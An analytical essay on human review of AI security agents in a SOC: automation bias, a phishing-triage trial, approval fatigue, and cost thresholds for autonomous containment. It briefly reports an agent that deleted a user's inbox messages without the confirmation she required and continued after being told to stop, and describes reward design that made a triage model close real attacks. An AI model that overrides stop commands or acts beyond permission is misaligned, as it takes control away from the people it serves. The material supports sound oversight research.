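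According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. The paper also reports Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may deliberately cause approval fatigue. In a security operations center, an attacker could do this by setting off hundreds of minor alerts before stealing payroll files.

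### Independent judgement

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, has a long history in aviation and medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

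How often people accept an AI's mistakes varies a lot. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they held favourable views of AI.

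None of these experiments involved security analysts. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, ran one that did.

### A phishing trial with 167 analysts

Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested Microsoft's own agent, which sorts the suspicious emails that employees report. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside the company, randomly assigned to three groups. The control group (52 people) saw emails in random order, with no sign of AI. The "aware" group (56) first saw the emails that the agent had classified as malicious, and also saw its verdicts and reasons. The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order, but without the verdicts, reasons or any mention of AI.

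The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would respond. To create each error, Bono reversed the agent's verdict on an email and attached a plausible false justification. For example, Bono gave a malicious email posing as Microsoft 365 the justification the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

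Every analyst judged 25 emails:

- four malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged;
- 19 harmless emails that it had correctly cleared;
- one malicious email that it had supposedly called benign;
- one harmless email that it had supposedly called malicious.

Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its benign verdicts were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and participants earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for correctly identifying a harmless one.

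| | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised attacks that the agent had flagged | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Recognised harmless emails that it had cleared | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Missed attacks that it had called benign | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Accepted its false alarms | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

Seeing an incorrect verdict of "benign" made analysts far more likely to miss an attack. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the verdicts had no effect (p = 0.001).

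Bono found no significant increase in the acceptance of false alarms and concluded that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. The evidence for this conclusion is limited because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer accepted to 25 more. But the aware group spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails, which suggests they investigated at least some of the agent's warnings.

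The analysts had reason to trust the benign verdicts, because Bono had told them that 95% of these were correct. Across the 20 emails that the agent had called benign, seeing the verdicts led each analyst to raise about four fewer false alarms and miss 0.29 more attacks, on average. That is a good trade unless a missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms, which it might well do if a phishing email leads to a stolen payroll password.

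### Whether people should recheck benign verdicts

The trial's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This assumes that they skip everything the agent calls benign. In the trial they judged all 25 emails, and Bono calculated what would have happened if they had skipped the rest. Working through the full queue took the aware group about 50 minutes and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be chance. (Bono's table labels these times as seconds per email, but the numbers fit together only as minutes for the whole queue.)

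Bono compares the aware and blind groups and attributes 83% of the gain to the agent's sorting of the queue, which lets analysts skip the emails it clears, and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. The gain also depends on the agent's accuracy. It is 6.5 if the agent makes no mistakes, as on the 93 emails, and 5.0 if the agent catches 80% of attacks and is right about 80% of the emails it labels malicious. Bono says those lower rates match Microsoft's measurements on larger samples. At the same lower rates, the gain falls to 3.1 if 20% of emails are malicious instead of about 12%.

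Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't recheck benign verdicts, because they usually agree with the agent and the work takes time. But the same numbers also suggest that human review is weakest when the agent has missed an attack. A SOC that counts on analysts to catch those misses would be relying on their review in the cases where the agent's verdict undermines it most.

For a rough comparison using the trial's numbers, suppose employees report 845 emails, 100 of them malicious, and the agent's accuracy rates are 80%. It would then label 745 emails benign, including 20 attacks.

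| Who rechecks the 745 emails | Attacks still missed | Analyst hours | New false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | about 9 | about 22 | about 100 |
| Analysts who don't see it | about 3 | about 30 | about 250 |

Bono calls the benefit of rechecking minimal, but even analysts who see the verdict would catch about 11 of the 20 missed attacks. Catching each one would take roughly two hours of work, and the false alarms would cause further trouble. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each attack could do. Rechecking is probably worthwhile for emails aimed at payroll staff, but probably not for mass-mailed scams.

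These estimates depend heavily on the planted errors, which Bono made from emails that the agent had judged correctly. An agent's natural mistakes may involve emails that also fool people, in which case analysts working without the verdict might miss more than 17%. The agent's perfect score on 11 malicious emails is also weak evidence that it catches every attack, since an agent that missed almost a quarter of attacks could get the same score one time in twenty.

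Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using another product, Dropzone AI, finished simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The earlier experiment with drone alerts showed that averages like these can hide the problem Bono found.

### The power to refuse

An approver may have the authority to refuse an action but no way to stop it. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her real inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and kept going when she told it to stop. In a SOC, a refusal has to reach the gateway, and the agent must have no other route to the account system.

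Reviewers may also need more options than yes and no. If the analyst suspects a theft but knows that the clerk has to approve the pay run, approving a lockout and refusing it are both bad options. Ending the session and phoning the clerk would be better. The *Singapore Consensus* describes an Amazon service that lets a person change the details of a proposed action before it runs. A payroll gateway could offer the same option, as long as it rechecks the changed request.

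Refusing can be risky for the analyst, too. If the analyst blocks a lockout and the thief is real, there will be a record that the analyst overruled a correct recommendation. An analyst who approves a mistaken lockout can put some of the blame on the tool. A SOC that wants honest refusals has to accept that some will turn out to be wrong. European law already requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the authority to override them, but formal authority doesn't remove the pressure to approve.

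Analysts also need the skill to know when to refuse approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI erodes this skill because people who delegate investigations get less practice at them. The paper draws on the "irony of automation", a 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of work, so it is still unclear how quickly SOC analysts lose these skills.

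### What analysts ask for and what they report

Analysts don't seem eager to hand over their judgement to AI, which is a hopeful sign. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about computer commands, usually what a command did, and 22% were requests for help with writing. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

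This shows what analysts chose to ask a chatbot that couldn't access the company's systems to look up an alert. Company policy also barred them from giving it confidential information, so asking for a verdict was often of little use. The analysts were volunteers at a single SOC, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were right or improved anyone's decisions. The study also doesn't show how the same analysts would react to an agent that gives a verdict on every alert without being asked, as the agent in Bono's trial did.

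Bromiley reports that in the 2026 SANS survey of 536 practitioners, about two-thirds said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The share reporting significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response rose from 45% in 2025 to 63%. While 49% said they were confident in AI classifying threats without human involvement, only 30% said the same about confirming that a threat was real.

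Self-reports can show what practitioners have noticed and how they feel about it, but they leave out mistakes that nobody caught. They also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the survey didn't ask how often each team used AI, and a team that uses it constantly will see more mistakes. The 32% who said that AI had never misled them may have good tools, or they may not check. Only 25% of respondents said they track recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, so many teams would struggle to tell whether their tools are good or they are missing mistakes.

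### Ways to strengthen review

The remedy with the best direct evidence is a blind second review, in which an analyst judges the case before seeing the agent's verdict. In Bono's trial, analysts who didn't see the verdict missed 17% of the planted attacks, compared with 46% for those who did. They also raised far more false alarms, so blind review is best reserved for cases where a missed attack would do serious harm. The SOC also has to hide anything else that could reveal the verdict, such as a severity label or a confident summary. Singh and colleagues cite research with a similar trade-off, in which delaying an AI's answer reduced over-reliance but risked making people ignore good advice.

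An AI reviewer can also work better when it is separate from the agent whose work it reviews. In Tsegai and colleagues' multi-agent system, the agent that made the final decision corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones, whereas agents that reviewed their own work had made their results worse.

Random samples of closed alerts can reveal how often a tool misses attacks, although they won't catch most of the individual misses. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day, five of which are attacks, and an analyst fully reinvestigates 50 chosen at random. If q is the share of closed alerts that are attacks and n is the number sampled, the chance of finding at least one is

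1 − (1 − q)ⁿ = 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

After 20 days, the SOC will have checked 1,000 alerts and should expect to have found about five attacks, enough to show that it has a problem. The other 95 of the month's 100 missed attacks will remain among the closed alerts. At ten minutes per alert, the daily sample takes one analyst a full shift of a little over eight hours. The analyst should not see the original verdict while reviewing an alert, because automation bias would make the miss rate look too low.

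A SOC can learn more from the same review effort by sampling some groups of alerts more heavily, such as those on payroll accounts or those the agent closed after its searches returned nothing. It then has to weight the results to estimate the overall miss rate. According to Bromiley, 52% of practitioners validate their AI through periodic reviews, and 41% run it in parallel with traditional systems. These checks are useful, but a traditional detector may miss the same attacks as the AI.

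Planted test cases address a different problem, which is that people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Airport screeners face this problem because almost no bags contain weapons. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that when threats are rare, screeners become less inclined to report one and so miss more of them. Many airports therefore insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners afterwards that the threat was fictional. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments in which planted targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets. It adds that screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

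A SOC could test its analysts by occasionally replaying a known attack with a false benign verdict, or by asking them to approve an obviously wrong lockout. The gateway would have to recognise the test and block the action, whatever the analyst answered. In Anthropic's similar experiment, approving the dangerous command never ran it.

The airport evidence may not fully apply to security analysts. A screener examines one image for a few seconds, while an analyst may spend ten minutes searching several systems, so each test takes much more time. Analysts may also learn to recognise the fakes, particularly if the SOC keeps replaying the same past incidents. If planted attacks make analysts more inclined to report threats, the analysts will probably raise more false alarms too.

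Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers before they tire and giving people regular practice without AI. Bromiley, who teaches for SANS, said in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* that a class can teach how tools fail and what to verify, but not how much to doubt a particular output. People learn that through practice, preferably where mistakes do little harm. The payroll team could investigate a few old sign-in alerts each month without the agent, then compare their answers with what happened.

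## When a tool should act without waiting for a person

If the analyst on call takes 40 minutes to answer, a thief can read payroll files for 40 minutes. The argument for letting tools act alone starts from that delay and has three premises:

1. Attacks now do serious harm within minutes.
2. Waiting for approval costs more than the tool's occasional mistakes.
3. The tool is accurate enough to keep its mistakes occasional.

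Whether the second and third premises hold depends on the action, so the argument can hold for ending a session but not for isolating the payroll server.

### How fast attacks move

Most figures on attack speed come from companies that sell security. CrowdStrike (2026) sells endpoint software that can respond automatically. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises findings from Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports figures from Unit 42, part of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, and from Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. These companies benefit when customers feel hurried, but they also see far more break-ins than most people do.

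| Interval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From the first machine to a second, criminal break-ins in 2025 | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| From break-in to data theft, fastest cases | 72 minutes | Unit 42, via Columbus |
| An AI agent's complete attack on a decoy, July 2026 | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Amazon, via Columbus |
| From break-in to hand-off to a second criminal group, 2025 | 22 seconds (median) | Kutscher |
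| From break-in to detection, 2025 | 14 days (median) | Kutscher |

The measure in the first row is called breakout time. CrowdStrike introduced it in 2018, when the average was nearly two hours. The company is now moving away from it because its executives think AI agents leave too little time to measure.

The 22-second hand-off figure is the most dramatic and probably the least useful, though Google Cloud (2026) writes that such fast hand-offs make human-speed triage "obsolete". It shows how soon a second group of attackers could start, not how soon it does damage, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. Hand-offs of this kind featured in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

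At the other extreme, the median time to detection was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. A forty-minute wait for approval makes little difference to attacks like these. But in the case closest to the payroll theft, described in a later report by CrowdStrike (2026), a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

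AI agents are making attackers faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person at a keyboard. At that rate, an agent would issue 1,000 commands in the 40 minutes that the analyst's phone rang. But a whole attack can take hours. Unit 42 describes one in which agents did weeks of work in less than ten hours, which would leave time for a person to step in if someone noticed early enough.

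Defenders are often slow to respond. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. Its volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a staffed SOC should do much better. But SANS asks organisations whether anyone would be paged within the hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and many might have to answer no.

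### A threshold for acting

Whether the tool should wait depends on the chance p that the alert is real, the loss D avoided by acting now instead of after review, and the loss C that the action causes if the alert is false.

Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the action does needless harm when there is no attack. Waiting has an expected cost of pD. The tool should therefore act when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

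p > C / (C + D).

This threshold is calculated the same way as the earlier one for escalating an alert, except that D includes only the extra loss from waiting, not whatever the thief takes before the tool could act.

Suppose the thief does $500 of harm a minute. D is then $20,000 if the analyst takes 40 minutes to answer and $4,000 if it takes eight.

| Action | C | Threshold if D = $20,000 | Threshold if D = $4,000 |
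|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | $200 | about 1% | about 5% |
| Disable the account | $2,000 | about 9% | about 33% |
| Isolate the payroll server | $80,000 | 80% | about 95% |

If 9% of alerts are real, as in the earlier example, the tool should end the session immediately but ask before isolating the server. Ending the session avoids an expected loss of $1,800 (9% of $20,000) at an expected cost of $182 (91% of $200). Isolating the server avoids the same $1,800 at an expected cost of $72,800. Disabling the account is nearly a tie when D is $20,000, so a small error in any of the estimates could change whether the tool should act or ask. A second, independent check that raised p to 64%, as in the earlier example, would justify disabling the account without asking, but not isolating the server.

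Faster review raises every threshold for acting without a person, so a SOC that reviews alerts quickly has less need for autonomous tools. But cutting review from 40 minutes to eight doesn't help if the thief finishes in five. Autonomy doesn't help either if the harm is complete before the tool can act. It is most useful against harm that happens after the tool could respond but before a person could.

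For simplicity, the table also gives every action the same D. Ending the session probably avoids less, because it stops the thief only until the next sign-in. Once the tool has ended the session, isolating the server also avoids less. If ending the session avoids $15,000 of the $20,000, isolating the server avoids only another $5,000, and its threshold rises from 80% to 94%.

For many alerts, the alternative to automatic action is no action, because nobody will review them. In the Dropzone AI survey that Kelly reports, only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. If nobody will look at an alert, D is the entire loss that the action could prevent. That strengthens the case for acting automatically on neglected alerts when a mistake would do little harm. But C rises too, because nobody may notice a mistaken action either.

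A tool can also wait a minute to gather more evidence before it decides, which the rule does not account for. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) models intrusion response as an optimal stopping problem, which means choosing the best time to act as new information arrives. Its strategies could determine when a system should respond automatically and when it should alert a person.

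An agent could also record its estimates for later review. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a test in which agents must justify containment by weighing data security against availability and business continuity, and must predict what would happen if they did nothing. These answers roughly describe C and D in words. If the agent also gave numbers, an auditor could compare its estimates with what happened.

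### Whether the tool knows the odds

The rule depends on an accurate p, and a tool's confidence score may be a poor estimate of it. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained small language models to sort alerts in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. All of these models stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example used that number. Such a model would isolate the payroll server whenever it answered "malicious" if the threshold were 80%, but would never isolate anything if the threshold were 95%. In a related task, *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that models were systematically overconfident about whether code was secure.

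*SENTINEL-RL* hands a decision to a person when its policy spreads its probabilities too evenly across the options, which indicates uncertainty. This rule does not catch errors in which the policy assigns a high probability to the wrong option.

Training can also build in a threshold that nobody chose. In one of Canale's experiments, the reward for the verdict was:

| | Alert is false | Alert is real |
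|---|---|---|
| Model closes it | +1 | −1 |
| Model sends it to review | 0 | +0.5 |

If an alert has probability p of being a real attack, closing it scores (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, and sending it to review scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, even for an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack before this training and between 43% and 86% afterwards, depending on the run. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but couldn't test the idea, because the model's stated confidence never changed.

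A vendor's error rate can mislead as well. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out that a tool can meet any limit on wrongful actions by never acting. The relationship is

R = A × Q,

where R is the share of all alerts on which the tool acts wrongly, A is the share on which it acts, and Q is the share of its actions that are wrong. A tool that acts on 5% of alerts and is wrong every time still has an R of 5%. A SOC should therefore ask for A and Q separately. For containment, 1 − Q is the average p among the alerts on which the tool acted, which is the number to compare with the threshold.

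Suppose a tool takes 20 containment actions a day and three of them are wrongful, so 1 − Q is 85%. If it acts 20 minutes sooner than a reviewer would, D is $10,000 at $500 a minute. The tool's 85% is well above the threshold of about 17% for disabling an account, but just below the threshold of about 89% for isolating the payroll server.

### False alarms that attackers provoke

Even a well-calibrated p is based on past alerts, and an attacker can create new ones. The one-line rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords already has this weakness, because anyone can lock out the payroll director by typing ten wrong passwords. An attacker could do more damage by provoking a tool that isolates servers. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in general terms that automated actions without adequate safeguards can open new attack paths. There appears to be no public case of an attacker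 provoking an AI security agent in this way, although few agents have had the authority to do much damage.

An attacker can make a cheap action expensive by triggering it many times. Provoking 1,000 needless session endings, at $200 each, would cost the company $200,000. Adding about 9,000 false alarms to the 1,100 daily alerts in the earlier example would also reduce the share that are real from 9% to 1%, which is roughly the threshold for ending a session.

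One convincing false alarm about the payroll server would cause $80,000 of damage. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% might not help much, because the attacker would craft the evidence to score as high as possible. It's better to require evidence that is hard to fake, such as a successful sign-in instead of a failed one.

The SOC can also cap the total cost of automatic actions. A limit of $10,000 a night would let the tool end 50 sessions. As with the budget for Restores, the tool should page an analyst before it reaches the limit.

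### Many machines at once

The threshold applies to one action at a time, but automated mistakes often come in groups. Suppose isolating a healthy laptop costs $500. With D at $20,000, the threshold is about 2%, so the tool may isolate a laptop on quite weak evidence. If a faulty update then makes 5,000 laptops look slightly suspicious, the tool isolates all of them. The total cost would probably be much more than $2.5 million (5,000 × $500), because employees couldn't borrow a colleague's laptop and technicians couldn't reach everyone quickly. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage had a different cause, but it also left technicians with too many computers to repair quickly.

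A sudden surge of alerts is therefore a reason to pause. But ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) can also hit many machines at once, and pausing then could be disastrous. One answer is to let the tool isolate the first 20 laptops and page an analyst. It could continue without waiting for the analyst only if a check that doesn't rely on the same detector confirmed that something was encrypting files.

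### Duties that have no price

Some limits should apply whatever the result of the calculation. Suppose the tool could raise p from 9% to 50% by reading the clerk's private messages. The formula would reflect the better evidence but not the invasion of privacy. The company could add $300 to C as a "privacy cost", but that wouldn't exempt it from data protection law.

Legal and privacy limits should instead determine which actions are available, and the threshold should be used to choose only among those. Silva's separate budget for wrongful responses works in a similar way. If the company's own policy makes the tool wait dangerously long for approval, managers should change the policy beforehand rather than let the tool break it at 02:16 because D looks large.

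The formula also doesn't account for who bears each loss. The company avoids most of D, while the clerk bears part of C, perhaps as a lost night's work or an awkward conversation with a manager. A company that counts only the money it loses will set C too low and lock out too many people.

### The debate over autonomous response

Vendors make the case for speed most forcefully. According to MeriTalk, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote that defending against AI-accelerated attackers "requires operating at machine speed". *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) urges defenders to take AI "off the leash". They are right about cheap actions, which even a 1% chance of an attack can justify. Faster attacks raise D, but mistakenly isolating the payroll server still costs $80,000. For the tool to isolate that server when p is 9%, D would have to be about $809,000, some 40 times the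 figure used here.

Others would replace approval with supervision. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) says that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and that requiring a person to approve their actions isn't always the best safeguard. Ferguson's *Assume Autonomy* (2026) calls on security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery before machines make decisions too quickly for people to control.

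Supervision suits mistakes that do harm slowly. A supervisor would have time to reverse the payroll lockout, but perhaps not to restart the cooling pump. Supervision also requires someone to be watching, so a supervised tool is acting alone if nobody is at the desk at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

Government agencies prioritize reversibility. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Taken literally, the approval requirement would leave almost no autonomous actions, since even ending a session changes state. The sensible reading is that people can approve a narrow class of actions in advance.

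A good reason to prefer reversible actions, even when the formula favours a drastic one, is that every input to the formula is an estimate. If an estimate is wrong, someone can undo the action and limit the damage. This preference slows the defence in the rare cases where only a drastic action would work. The agency's position is closer to the vendors' than it sounds, because its guidance supports running several response playbooks at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, as long as people oversee the high-impact decisions.

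### Containment that expires

A promising compromise is to let the tool act immediately but narrowly, and to have the action expire unless a person renews it. This reduces C. Most of the $80,000 cost of isolating the payroll server comes from missing the bank's 06:00 deadline. If the tool isolates the server at 02:17 for 45 minutes, the server is back at 03:02, early enough to finish the one-hour pay run. If the interruption costs $1,000, the threshold falls from 80% to about 5%, so the tool can act on an alert with a 9% chance of being real.

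The same command at 04:30 would keep the server offline until 05:15, so wages would be late. C would return to roughly $80,000 and the threshold to 80%. A policy for temporary containment therefore has to account for the time of day. The earlier sample policy forbids the agent from isolating the payroll server at all, so the SOC would also have to write a narrow exception.

A narrower action can help as much as a shorter one. Blocking only the clerk's account from the payroll server would stop the thief from using that account there but let everyone else keep working.

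The containment has to last until someone reviews it. If it ends after 15 minutes and the analyst takes 40, the thief gets 25 minutes with the files, and acting early avoids only $7,500 of the $20,000 loss. The Dutch institute took 19 hours to respond, so a 45-minute containment would have expired long before then. Letting the tool renew its own action would solve that problem, but it would also make the containment permanent without approval, which the time limit is meant to prevent.

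The SOC should therefore decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. An employee's laptop might stay isolated until morning, but the system might reconnect the payroll server and page a second analyst.

There appears to be no independent evaluation of expiring containment in a deployed product. Darktrace, which sells autonomous response, argues that the technology can act during the time before staff begin repairs, and cites Mandiant's finding that over half of ransomware compromises happen outside working hours. But its example is an incident it believes its product would have prevented, not one the product stopped.

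A SOC could collect some of this evidence itself by recording, for each temporary containment, how long the analyst took to respond, what work the action interrupted, and whether the analyst found a real attack. If analysts found real attacks in 18 of 200 cases, p would be about 9%. At least some of these reviews would need to be blind, so that analysts don't renew a containment just because the tool started it.
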